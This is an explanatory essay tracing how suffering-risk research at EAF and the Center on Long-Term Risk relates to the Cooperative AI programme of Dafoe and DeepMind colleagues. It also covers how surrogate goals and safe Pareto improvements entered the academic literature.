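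Knutsson's criticism was much harsher: he considered the guidelines an attempt to suppress pessimistic ideas in ethics, and he gave examples of how EAF's managers had acted on them. After a journal accepted his paper *The World Destruction Argument*, which challenges moral views of the kind Beckstead had defended, Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract, and offered to help. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not pursue it. Vollmer told Knutsson that he himself might have discouraged someone from posting a question about the paper on the forum if the question had used the phrase "world destruction".

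Knutsson also doubted that fear of violence was the whole explanation. Classical utilitarians want to maximise happiness minus suffering, and critics have long objected that their theory could require killing everyone and replacing them with happier beings. So if dangerous implications are a reason for silence, that reason applies to classical utilitarianism too. This is a good point about consistency, though Beckstead did ask longtermists in general to discuss moral uncertainty and other ideas that push against extremism. Nor does the inconsistency show that EAF's fear was insincere. EAF's staff had an obvious reason to worry most about their own readers, since the staff would share the blame if a reader turned violent.

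It is still unclear whether the grant depended on the guidelines. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without them. When he asked both organisations, Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its published explanation, and Torges declined to answer. But the Center on Long-Term Risk itself connected the two in its plans for 2020, where it wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks and gave the grant as an example. The guidelines also listed better access to large donors among their benefits. EAF's managers therefore knew that restraint could help them raise money, whether or not anyone had made it a condition.

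### A more neutral name

When the group became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in March 2020, most of the reasons it gave for dropping its old names had nothing to do with suffering. The staff found "Foundational Research Institute" confusing and grandiose for a small group, and British law restricts the word "institute". The name suggested that they mainly wrote academic papers, but they also made grants, held workshops and gave career advice. EAF's name no longer described what it did, and after the move to London people could easily confuse it with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

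The staff and members of their community came up with more than 600 ideas for a new name. They wanted one that was easy to understand and respectable, including in academia. They decided to state their focus on suffering in the tagline and mission statement rather than in the name. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, academics and other people outside effective altruism tend to associate "suffering" with direct charity or activism on present-day problems, so a "more neutral name" worked better for them. The staff thought "risk" still conveyed the aim of preventing bad outcomes to some degree.

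This is the clearest evidence that the group chose its words to suit academics. But neither of the old names had contained the word "suffering" either, so the staff did not remove it. They also said openly what they were leaving out and why, and the announcement described their work as reducing "risks of astronomical suffering". If this was relabelling, it was mild, since anyone who read the mission statement would learn the group's purpose.

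### Unpublished research and the end of the guidelines

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also left much of its research unpublished. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022*, it said it did so because it considered drawing attention to s-risks potentially harmful. It had given the same explanation a year earlier.

CLR did not specify the harm in these reviews. The 2019 guidelines suggest one possibility, that a reader might conclude that extinction would be better than a terrible future. CLR's argument about threats suggests another, that the more people know about what altruists fear most, the more easily they can threaten to cause it. CLR may have had both in mind.

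The group had circulated some of its work privately since at least 2019. Vollmer and colleagues recommended sharing sensitive texts with other researchers in documents kept off the public internet, and said EAF had successfully raised awareness of s-risks this way. That year the group gave its workshop participants nine internal articles and working papers. Caution was only one reason so little appeared in public. The group listed its failure to produce enough written research among its mistakes of 2019, and in 2022 much of its work was unfinished.

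The policy made the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) harder for outsiders to judge, as CLR acknowledged. It also slowed recruitment. In 2022 the staff had individual contact with more than 150 people who might contribute, and thought that perhaps five to ten of them could become valuable members of the community. CLR expected growth to stay slow unless it reached more people within effective altruism. Technical work on bargaining was easier to publish, because a paper on how two AI systems divide a resource doesn't have to describe a terrible future.

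EAF had promised to assess the guidelines at the end of 2020. CLR put this off until 2021 and then, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, extended its commitment to them until at least the end of 2022, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. It had spent less time on the assessment than it wanted and planned a more thorough one for 2022. It was also considering doing more podcasts, forum posts and public talks after revisiting its communication strategy. Its review of 2022 mentions neither the guidelines nor the assessment, so it is unclear whether CLR renewed the guidelines or let them lapse. EAF ceased operations in 2025, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page.

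The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) never stopped naming s-risks in public. It published a beginner's guide to reducing them, and in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* it still gave reducing s-risks as the purpose of its work, which it described as mainly research on preventing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems.

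## Where did the name and programme of Cooperative AI come from?

Eight researchers, none of whom worked for the s-risk group, introduced the name Cooperative AI in December 2020. Seven worked at DeepMind, one of them also at the University of Waterloo. The eighth, Allan Dafoe, was a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several of the DeepMind researchers had been studying whether machines can learn to cooperate, and Dafoe had been studying how AI might affect relations between states, including the risk of war.

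### Social dilemmas at DeepMind

In a social dilemma, everyone does better if everyone cooperates, but each has some reason not to. In the standard example, the prisoner's dilemma, the players choose only once. Machines in the real world would usually have to act many times while their surroundings change, so researchers at DeepMind studied what they called sequential social dilemmas.

Suppose several agents pick fruit in an orchard where the fruit grows back only if they leave some on the trees. No single act of picking is a betrayal, but if every agent picks as fast as it can, the orchard dies and they all end up with less. The agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to prefer those that bring rewards. Researchers can then watch whether they learn restraint.

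Joel Leibo, Thore Graepel and three co-authors published a paper on sequential social dilemmas in 2017. A year later, Edward Hughes, Leibo, Kevin McKee, Graepel and others reported that agents cooperate better in some of these dilemmas if they are averse to unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo, McKee and Graepel later wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* with Dafoe and three others, and it cites both papers.

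DeepMind was much better known for its work on competitive games. Its programs for Go and StarCraft played two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to cooperate about. Such games are convenient for researchers because efficient methods exist for finding an optimal strategy. A player who uses an optimal strategy doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent expects, so the clash between a system that demands 70 units and one that demands 50 can't arise.

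Dafoe and colleagues thought that machine-learning researchers paid too much attention to games of pure conflict. There are 144 distinct games for two players with two options each, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. The team also sorted papers on multi-agent problems by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted citations to them. About 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent papers.

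The team called its keywords a rough proxy, and a list of possible games doesn't show how often each kind occurs in real life. But the difference in citations is large, and it gave researchers a reason unrelated to s-risks to study cooperation.

### Dafoe's governance agenda

Dafoe came to the subject from international relations. Clifton cites an article on the balance between attack and defence that Dafoe and Ben Garfinkel published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. By then Dafoe had also written a long research agenda on how governments and companies should manage the arrival of advanced AI.

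Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, concentrated on extreme risks and listed four sources of catastrophe:

- AI could help dictatorships survive, for example through better surveillance and lie detection.
- It could lead to war between great powers, perhaps because one of them fears that a rival is about to become much stronger.
- People could build superhuman AI whose goals conflict with human values, which might cause human extinction.
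- Competition could gradually wear away what people value, because each competitor repeatedly has to choose between pursuing its values and keeping up with the others.

The second and fourth are failures of cooperation, and the third becomes more likely if companies or countries race each other and neglect safety research to save time. Dafoe therefore had his own reasons to care about cooperation between powerful rivals. In 2020 he returned to the causes of great-power war, suggesting with colleagues that peace may depend on avoiding abrupt shifts in power. A rising state may be unable to promise convincingly that it won't exploit its strength later, so its rival may prefer to fight now.

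Dafoe's list of catastrophes does not include suffering, but he wrote for people who prioritize extreme stakes, "such as many in the Effective Altruism community", and the s-risk group was also part of that community. The two lines of work may have been independent, but Clifton wrote that the s-risk group's interests in AI governance overlapped with those in Dafoe's agenda.

### Choosing the name

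Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019, four months before the s-risk group published Clifton's agenda. The date doesn't show which parts of the paper were in the draft, or whether it used the name "Cooperative AI". In June 2020 the team circulated a statement about Cooperative AI to possible co-organisers of the NeurIPS workshop, and they published it that September. So the project was under way before Clifton's agenda came out, but the name may be more recent.

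Dafoe and colleagues explained that they wanted a new name because the existing terms "multi-agent AI", "game theory" and "strategic interaction" did not indicate the purpose of the research. Fields such as AI safety, fairness and interpretability are named after their goals, and they wanted to name cooperation as a goal in the same way. They thought this would also help researchers keep their long-term goals in mind.

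They were also wary of attractive names, warning that without a precise definition, Cooperative AI could acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and blur into trustworthy AI or beneficial AI. Their definition is precise about the aim of improving joint welfare, but it covers subjects as different as machine translation and voting rules. They defended this breadth by describing a research field as a bet on which conversations will be productive. They were betting that people who worked on these subjects would learn more from one another if they shared a goal and vocabulary.

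They also had a reason to start soon, because cooperation often depends on conventions that are hard to change once everybody follows them, such as which side of the road to drive on. If companies deploy many AI systems before anyone has thought about how the systems should deal with one another, the systems could settle into bad conventions.

The name was therefore partly a way to attract people, but to a goal that the team stated in the paper. If Dafoe and colleagues relabelled anything, it was most likely Dafoe's earlier concern with extreme risks, which is much less prominent in the paper than in his 2018 agenda. It was not a concern with s-risks, which they had not written about as a group.

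### Four dimensions of cooperation

Dafoe and colleagues described cooperative opportunities along four dimensions. The most basic is how far the agents' interests agree, which ranges from full agreement, where whatever helps one agent helps the others, to full conflict, where whatever helps one harms the other. Most situations lie in between, and the team called these mixed-motive. For example, two companies may want to do business together but disagree about the price.

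Who is cooperating also matters, since a method that works among machines may fail with people. Self-driving cars that handled other automated cars well have struggled with human drivers, who may assert themselves by inching forward at a junction. Organisations and states complicate cooperation further because their members must cooperate with one another as well as with outsiders.

Researchers can take the perspective of one participant or of everyone. A designer takes the individual perspective when building a navigation app to find its user the fastest route, and the planner's perspective when setting a congestion charge to reduce delays for the whole city. The two can conflict, since an app that sends every user down the same side street may leave them all worse off.

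The last dimension is how the research relates to neighbouring fields, above all AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Dafoe and colleagues called alignment a "vertical" problem, between a person and the machine that works for them. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems, between parties whose wishes all count. Making an email assistant follow its owner's wishes is a vertical problem, while getting two owners' assistants to agree on a meeting date is a horizontal one.

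Clifton worked on horizontal problems as well, since AI systems could do exactly what their owners want and still fight each other. But Dafoe and colleagues mostly took the agents' basic preferences as given, so their programme largely left out preventing an AI from wanting others to suffer, which the s-risk group would have counted as work on malevolence.

### Four capabilities

Most of the paper is about what agents need in order to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues grouped these needs into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and used simple games to show why one may not be enough without the next.

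Sometimes agents only need to understand each other to cooperate. For example, two researchers are choosing between problems C and D. One prefers C whatever the other does. Her colleague only wants them to work on the same problem. If he knows what she prefers, they both choose C and each get a payoff of 1. If he guesses wrongly and chooses D, he gets 0 and she gets 0.5. They don't need promises or contracts, because he will gladly choose C once he knows she prefers it.

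In the stag hunt game, players may fail to cooperate even when they understand the payoffs perfectly. Two hunters who hunt a stag together get 1 each, but a hunter who tries it alone loses 1.2. Hunting hares brings 0 whatever the other does. So each should hunt the stag only if the other is more than about 55% likely to join. Communication can solve this problem. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, both will hunt the stag. The listener has good reason to believe it, because a hunter who planned to hunt hares would gain nothing by lying.

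Talk is less useful when interests conflict, because people may lie or pretend not to hear. Suppose a self-driving car needs to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Another driver will make room if the car moves straight on, but not if it might stay in front. The car can promise to keep moving, but once it is in the lane it may have no reason to keep its promise. If it can make a commitment the other driver trusts, it gets across and the other driver loses almost nothing.

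Agents may need institutions to make such commitments possible or to coordinate large groups. The team used "institutions" broadly, to include conventions and informal norms as well as courts, auctions and voting systems. On a file-sharing network, for instance, users may at first refuse to share with people who give nothing in return. The network's operators can later build this norm into the software, so that anyone who doesn't contribute gets slower service.

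James Fearon, whose explanations of war Tomasik and Clifton had used, spoke at the workshop for which the team prepared the paper. He suggested that designing institutions is a harder and more important problem than teaching agents to play existing games well. Institutional design was also the part of the programme that went furthest beyond what DeepMind's learning agents had been doing, because it involves changing the dilemma rather than learning how to behave in it.

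The team proposed that researchers build training environments in which these skills are necessary, difficult, learnable and measurable. This made the programme attractive to machine-learning researchers, who are used to making progress by improving a score.

### How the paper compares with Clifton's agenda

| | Clifton | Dafoe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated motive** | To prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between transformative AI systems | To help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare |
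| **Worst case considered** | AI systems fight a destructive conflict or carry out catastrophic threats | Global failures that cost millions of lives, such as pandemics and nuclear war |
| **Disciplines drawn on** | International relations, game theory, behavioural economics, machine learning, decision theory, formal epistemology | Multi-agent systems, game theory, social choice, human-machine interaction, language processing, and the natural and social sciences |
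| **Intended readers** | People working on AI safety and strategy, then academics in related fields | AI researchers, especially in machine learning, and other scientists who study cooperation |
| **Treatment of threats** | A central problem, with surrogate goals as one possible remedy | A possible side effect, since skills that support promises also support threats |

Both texts take their theory of why cooperation fails from Fearon and Powell, and both cite Tennenholtz's work on programs that read each other's code. Specialists knew these sources well, so two groups could easily have found them separately.

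Other parts of Clifton's agenda don't appear in *Open Problems*, including s-risks, surrogate goals and the danger that an opponent might threaten whatever an AI's owner cares about most. The paper's main example of a global failure to cooperate is the COVID-19 pandemic. All countries would have gained from sharing data and supplies, but they found it hard to agree on who should pay and feared that others would break their promises in a crisis.

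Most of what *Open Problems* adds is about cooperation among people and about large groups. Clifton's agenda is about avoiding catastrophe between powerful actors. Dafoe and colleagues also cared about missed opportunities, and wanted AI to translate languages, teach, and help societies design better voting systems. Someone could therefore contribute to their programme without working on threats.

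These differences count against the idea that *Open Problems* is Clifton's agenda under a friendlier name. Someone who holds that view could reply that a successful relabelling would leave out precisely the alarming parts. But the argument would then depend on the similarities, and most of those are more simply explained by the sources both groups read.

Clifton's own agenda comes closer to relabelling s-risk research. Its introduction is about "catastrophic failures of cooperation" and does not mention s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk later explained that the agenda was meant to reduce agential s-risks by making AI systems more cooperative. So the s-risk group had already found a description of its work that other people could support when Dafoe and colleagues published theirs.

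### Contact between the authors

The clearest personal link is older than either text. In 2018 Tobias Baumann, a leading s-risk researcher, published a paper with Thore Graepel and John Shawe-Taylor on how to design incentives that teach learning agents to cooperate. Baumann was writing about surrogate goals around the same time, and Graepel later co-wrote *Open Problems* with seven others. Clifton cites the 2018 paper, but *Open Problems* does not.

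The acknowledgements show little further overlap. Clifton thanks 22 people by name for comments on drafts, and Dafoe and colleagues thank 25 for input and discussion. Only Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, is on both lists. János Kramár, who commented on Clifton's drafts, wrote a 2020 paper with Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and others about machines that play the board game Diplomacy. Graepel and Bachrach were both Dafoe's co-authors, so at least one of Clifton's early readers knew members of the team well.

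Clifton cites Dafoe's governance agenda and DeepMind's papers on social dilemmas, though not the August 2019 draft. Dafoe and colleagues do not cite Clifton, Baumann or Caspar Oesterheld, who helped develop the idea of surrogate goals. They were willing to cite research agendas from the AI safety community, since they cite one by Andrew Critch and David Krueger. By December 2020 Clifton's agenda had been public for a year, and Shah had read it. The paper does not show why the team left it out. They may have overlooked it, found it too specialised, or preferred not to associate a new field with s-risks.

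The two groups could also have exchanged ideas in person at the s-risk group's 2019 workshop near San Francisco. This could have encouraged Dafoe's team, but the team did not need it to get started, because both of the paper's main ingredients already existed. DeepMind's work on social dilemmas dates from 2017 at the latest, and Dafoe finished his governance agenda in August 2018.

### A third agenda, and CLR's own name for the field

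Critch and Krueger published their report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, or ARCHES, in mid-2020. They were worried about human extinction and similar catastrophes, and described 29 directions for technical research along with the possible harmful side effects of each. Dafoe and colleagues mention the report in a footnote as an agenda that partly emphasises cooperation.

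ARCHES also connects the two groups, because Critch gave Dafoe's team feedback and Krueger commented on Clifton's drafts. Within about a year, three teams had published agendas that dealt with cooperation between AI systems. One was mainly worried about suffering, one about extinction, and one wanted people and machines to solve their common problems better. If teams with such different aims were reaching similar questions, the origin of Cooperative AI can be explained without a hidden motive.

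The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was also looking for a name. In December 2020, the month *Open Problems* appeared, it announced that it would "build a field around bargaining in artificial learners". It hoped to attract people from machine learning and the longtermist community, and planned to publish papers on the basic technical problems, finish a collection of software for experiments, and give grants to others doing similar work. It was also considering a separate laboratory for "multi-agent AI safety research", because a group that did only machine learning might appeal to more applicants than CLR did.

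CLR already knew the name "Cooperative AI" when it wrote this, since its list of research from 2020 includes a paper that Oesterheld and Conitzer had presented at the Cooperative AI workshop. If CLR had been responsible for that name, it would probably not have announced a field under a different one in the same month. But its plan also shows that, as the relabelling account claims, it wanted a technical field whose name did not mention suffering and which people could join for other reasons. "Bargaining in artificial learners" was accurate, but it was much less inviting than "Cooperative AI" and did not indicate why outsiders should care.

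In March 2021 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) published an overview of its research for other people in AI safety. CLR stated at the outset that it was trying to reduce suffering risks (s-risks), and argued that everyone who cares about the long-term future has reason to make powerful AI systems more cooperative. It cited Cooperative AI and ARCHES as examples of work "motivated by considerations other than s-risks". CLR presented the new field as the work of potential allies rather than as its own project.

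CLR also thought that existing research on learning agents missed an important difficulty. The social dilemmas researchers had studied usually had one obvious way to cooperate, but real parties often agree that they should cooperate and disagree about how. In a game called Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If each insists on their own preference, both do badly.

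To see what this means for AI, CLR's researchers trained agents separately, as different companies would, and then had them play each other. They used a learning method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. The agents did not run into this problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but in repeated Bach or Stravinsky they often ended up with results worse for both than some available alternative.

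This is the equilibrium selection problem from Clifton's agenda in a form that machine-learning researchers could test. DeepMind's researchers had asked whether agents learn to cooperate at all. CLR was more worried about agents that had each learned to cooperate in a different way, which suggests what the s-risk group could add to a field it had not founded.

### The commentary in *Nature*

The name reached a much larger audience on 4 May 2021, when *Nature* published "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". Four of its six authors, Dafoe, Bachrach, Graepel and Kate Larson, had also co-written *Open Problems*. The other two were Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Dafoe and colleagues had thanked both for advice on the earlier paper.

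The commentary made the case for the same programme to scientists in general, and was shorter than *Open Problems*, a long survey for specialists. The commentary argued that AI will need social understanding and cooperative intelligence to fit well into society, and that researchers should stop thinking of intelligence mainly as something a single machine has. It also reported that a foundation would fund the research.

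In its online summary of *Open Problems*, which Dafoe wrote with colleagues, his research centre credits the paper with the creation of that $15 million foundation. The timing fits, since the announcement came less than five months after the paper. But the summary leaves out the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which funded the foundation, and the CLR staff who had been advising the Center since before the paper appeared. The paper may have given the funder a programme to support, but the funder already had its own reasons to look for one.

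## Which ideas moved from suffering-risk research into academic papers?

Two ideas from s-risk research had become academic papers by the end of 2021. One was the surrogate goal, a harmless goal that gives threateners something else to threaten. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalized it into a theory of "safe Pareto improvements", which they presented at the Cooperative AI workshop in December 2020. The other was that AI systems may fail to cooperate because they disagree about what is fair. CLR's researchers studied this problem with Allan Dafoe, who had helped found Cooperative AI.

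### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016 while working at FRI but did not publish the idea, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a post on his website in December 2017, two months before the date Timelines Wiki gives. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann described threats as "an important form of agential s-risks" and wanted to prevent the terrible outcomes of carrying them out.

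Baumann imagined Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays him. Alice therefore gives herself a new goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If she cares about this enough, Bob can threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere and she survives.

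People can't easily make themselves care about a sphere, but developers might be able to make an AI system care about one. Baumann imagined an AI that controls valuable resources and has learned what people care about. Other AI systems might try to extort it by threatening to kill people.

Suppose a target holds 10 units of some resource and a threatener demands 4. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 20 and the threatener loses 1. The target's AI delegate refuses 10% of the time, and the threatener carries out every refused threat.

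- Without a surrogate goal, the target expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 4.4, and the threatener expects 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 1 = 3.5.
- With a surrogate goal, a carried-out threat does the target no harm, so the target expects 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 10 = 6.4. The threatener still expects 3.5.

This assumes that the delegate concedes as often as before and that the threatener loses the same amount when the delegate refuses the surrogate threat. Suppose the delegate realises that the surrogate threat is harmless and refuses it 30% of the time. The threatener then expects only 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 from it. If the delegate still refuses the original threat only 10% of the time, the threatener will go back to the original, and the target will again expect 4.4.

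Baumann therefore wanted surrogate goals to be "threatener-neutral", meaning that they make threats neither more nor less attractive. If a surrogate goal made threats less attractive, threateners might punish the target for adopting it by attacking what it really cares about. If it made threats more attractive, there would be more of them. In the example, the target keeps all 10 units if nobody threatens it, so it loses 5.6 units per threat without a surrogate goal and 3.6 with one. It would be worse off overall if the surrogate goal made threats more than about 56% more common.

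Neutrality is hard to achieve because circumstances change. For example, better mining technology could make platinum spheres cheap. Baumann added in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is to the other.

The surrogate goal also has to be unrelated to what the target already values. If Alice chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal, Bob could attack both goals with a single death threat. And Bob has to believe that Alice cares about the sphere. But once she does, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use it to threaten her. Baumann hoped that AI systems could avoid this problem by letting others simulate them, or by having the surrogate goal from the start.

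Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI safety, had independently considered a similar idea and thought it would fail. He reasoned that once Alice really cares about the sphere, she has the same reason to protect it with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about it so that nobody can use it to threaten her. Baumann answered that Alice could commit to not changing her goals again, but admitted that it was unclear how.

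### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later worked on the idea with Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University. They explained it in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with the example of two countries that both want to annex a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A commission can demand the desert or leave it to the other country, and it can raise an army or send only the country's leader. Both commissions will raise armies, because a country without one invites invasion. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

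The parliaments don't know whether either commission would back down. But each can tell its commission to send only the leader, and to consider a dispute between two unarmed leaders as bad as war. These instructions apply only if the other parliament gives the same ones. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. If they would have gone to war, their leaders now have a harmless dispute instead. Every other outcome is as good for the countries as it was before.

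The commissions must fear the dispute as much as they would have feared war. Otherwise each would have less reason to back down, and the parliaments could no longer expect the same choices. Surrogate goals have to meet the same condition.

A Pareto improvement, as Oesterheld and Conitzer use the term, is a change that leaves nobody worse off. To define a safe one, let Γ be the original game and Γˢ the game that the principals tell their delegates to play. Π(Γ) is the outcome that the delegates reach in Γ, and uᵢ measures how much principal i values an outcome. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if, with certainty,

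uᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ uᵢ(Π(Γ)) for every principal i.

A safe Pareto improvement is strict if there is also some chance that at least one principal does better. The words "with certainty" distinguish it from an ordinary compromise. Two countries might share the desert because both expect to do better on average than if they left the matter to their commissions. But they would have to estimate what the commissions would have done, and they might disagree. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require such estimates.

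It does require some assumptions about the delegates, and Oesterheld and Conitzer made two:

- Delegates never choose an action that is worse for them than some other action whatever the others do, and removing such actions from the game does not change how they play.
- Suppose two games contain no such actions and differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. Delegates will then play them in the same way.

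The assumption about names can fail, since people often use names to coordinate. For example, two people who have to meet in a city but haven't agreed on a place may both go to its most famous landmark. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases.

They proved that a safe Pareto improvement can be stable. Each country could submit a computer program that plays the new game if the other country's program is identical, and otherwise keeps the other country's payoff as low as it can. Neither country can then gain by submitting a different program, as long as each would have done at least as well in the original game as it could against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff.

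Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that finding a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete in general, even for two players, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for large games. The problem becomes much easier if the delegates can first choose between meaningless tokens and the principals agree in advance what each combination of tokens will lead to. The principals can then assign "both demand" an outcome better than war.

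However, some good deals are not safe. Suppose two delegates are equally likely to reach an outcome that gives the first principal 4 and the second 0, or the reverse. Each principal expects 2, so both would do better on average by agreeing to a deal that gives each of them 3 for certain. But without the deal, one of them would have received 4, so the deal leaves that principal worse off. Accepting only safe deals can therefore mean giving up large expected gains.

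The stated motive also changed. Baumann had wanted to reduce agential s-risks, while Oesterheld and Conitzer asked how principals could improve on ordinary delegation without having to predict what their delegates would do. Their paper never mentions suffering, and its keywords include "bargaining" and "smart contracts". In the acknowledgements, they credit a grant from the US National Science Foundation, but also say that Oesterheld did some of the early work at FRI. They thank Baumann, Clifton, Gloor and Tomasik, among others, for comments.

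Surrogate goals are the best example so far of an idea that began in s-risk research and reached academics with a different justification. Oesterheld and Conitzer gave the idea a new name and extended it to games without threats, such as two robots that have to share a resource. They also made explicit assumptions that Baumann had left informal.

People close to Cooperative AI could also have heard of the idea before the field had a name. The acknowledgements mention a 2017 talk at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Dafoe was working by 2020, and another at the s-risk group's research retreat in May 2019. They don't show that Dafoe attended either talk.

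### Kovařík's objections

Vojta Kovařík, who had also commented on Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper, published *Formalizing Objections against Surrogate Goals* in 2021. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists it among writings on the idea. Kovařík doubted that the conditions for using safe Pareto improvements would often hold in practice. Principals must delegate their decisions, bind their delegates to unusual instructions and convince each other they have done so. Oesterheld replied that it was easy to think of somewhat plausible situations where these conditions hold, and that he knew of nobody who had made grand claims about people using the method.

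Kovařík also pointed out that there may be several safe Pareto improvements. In the desert example, the countries could agree that if their leaders clash, the first country peacefully gets the desert, or they could agree that the second does. Both countries prefer either arrangement to war, but each prefers the one that gives it the desert. They could end up in the same kind of standoff over which arrangement to adopt.

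Oesterheld considered this a limitation rather than an objection, and compared it to complaining that the smallpox vaccine doesn't cure cancer. In the games that inspired surrogate goals, one outcome is far worse than all the others. Any safe Pareto improvement that can't be improved further removes most of that harm, so a country can accept whichever one the other proposes and still gain a lot. This is a good reply for the desert example, where war is much worse than losing the oil. But at least one country must be willing to accept the other's proposal, because if both insist on their favourite, they are back in the original game.

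The choice may also become harder as the methods become more powerful. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, tested several methods on randomly generated games. When the players could pay each other, safe Pareto improvements were available more often, but the players also tended to have more to argue about, because payments let one side take a larger share of the gains.

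Oesterheld had more sympathy for the view that people don't need to work on surrogate goals. On this view, researchers should instead solve the basic problems of decision theory and game theory as they apply to AI. If they succeed, AI systems will by themselves discover safe Pareto improvements or something better, and if they fail, adding surrogate goals by hand won't help. Clifton's agenda raised a similar doubt about research on bargaining in general.

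### Agents that disagree about fairness

CLR had already shown in its March 2021 overview that separately trained agents could each learn to cooperate and still do badly together. CLR researchers and Dafoe examined this problem in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021). Julian Stastny, the lead author, did part of the work as an intern at CLR, and Clifton was a co-author.

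They studied games with several efficient outcomes that the agents rank differently. Suppose one outcome gives agent A 4 units and agent B 1, another gives each agent 2, and both agents get nothing if they fail to coordinate. An agent that wants the largest total will insist on the first outcome, while one that cares about equality will insist on the second. Both agents are trying to cooperate, but they follow different norms, like the systems that demanded 70 and 50 out of 100 units.

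The environments included a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, and variants of the Coin Game, in which two agents move around a grid and collect coins. Some agents learned with LOLA, which CLR had used before. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen measure of joint welfare and punishes an opponent that departs from it. These agents cooperated well if they used the same measure, but otherwise each could mistake the other's attempt to cooperate for a betrayal and punish it.

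The team addressed this by making agents "norm-adaptive". Such an agent recognises when the other is following a different but acceptable norm, and can switch to that norm instead of punishing the other. In the experiments, agents with different norms then cooperated considerably more often.

But it did not remove the conflict of interest. If A knows that B will accept either outcome in the example, A can insist on the one that gives it 4 units and B only 1. B can protect itself by accepting only the equal division, but then both get nothing if A also refuses to compromise. An agent that accepts more norms will reach agreement more often, but others can exploit it more easily.

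The motive changed less here than it had with surrogate goals. CLR had described its earlier experiments in an overview that began with s-risks, while the title of the 2021 paper describes the problem as a challenge for Cooperative AI. But the agents and their difficulties were much the same in both.

The paper is also better evidence that two lines of work met than that one group adopted a new label. Yoram Bachrach, an earlier co-author of Dafoe's, gave feedback. Open Philanthropy helped fund both Dafoe and his co-author Johannes Treutlein, whom CLR also supported. People from the two groups worked together openly on a problem that each had reasons to study.

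*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, a later paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), connects the two ideas. It cites the work on normative disagreement as a reason to expect that agents may make incompatible demands, then considers how safe Pareto improvements could limit the damage if agents can read each other's code. The agents would only have to agree to replace a fight with something less harmful, even if they still disagreed about what is fair.

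### Later theory

Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that principals could not estimate how their delegates would play. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied players who make such estimates and act on them. These players submit programs that can "renegotiate". If the programs' original choices would lead to a wasteful outcome, the programs replace it with one that is better for both players. This requires compatible programs on both sides, but nobody has to give a delegate an artificial goal. The method guarantees each player a certain minimum, and DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé proved that it can't guarantee more.

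Other work has relaxed the requirement to inspect a program before it acts. *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, which Sauerberg worked on with Oesterheld, uses commitments that others can check afterwards, as a court checks whether someone has kept a contract. Oesterheld and Conitzer also extended the theory to cases where someone chooses which game other people will play. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025), for example, they ask whether it is better to let Alice and Bob play Chicken or to give them $5 each.

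In November 2026 Sauerberg and Oesterheld added a scheme that uses outside bettors. Suppose two drivers each lose 9 if neither swerves. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The drivers agree that each will write down "dare" or "swerve", and that both will then swerve regardless of what they wrote. Afterwards they make payments that leave each with what the written choices would have brought. If both wrote "dare", each must go from 3 to −9, so each pays 12 to an outsider who bought the right to the total of 24 in advance.

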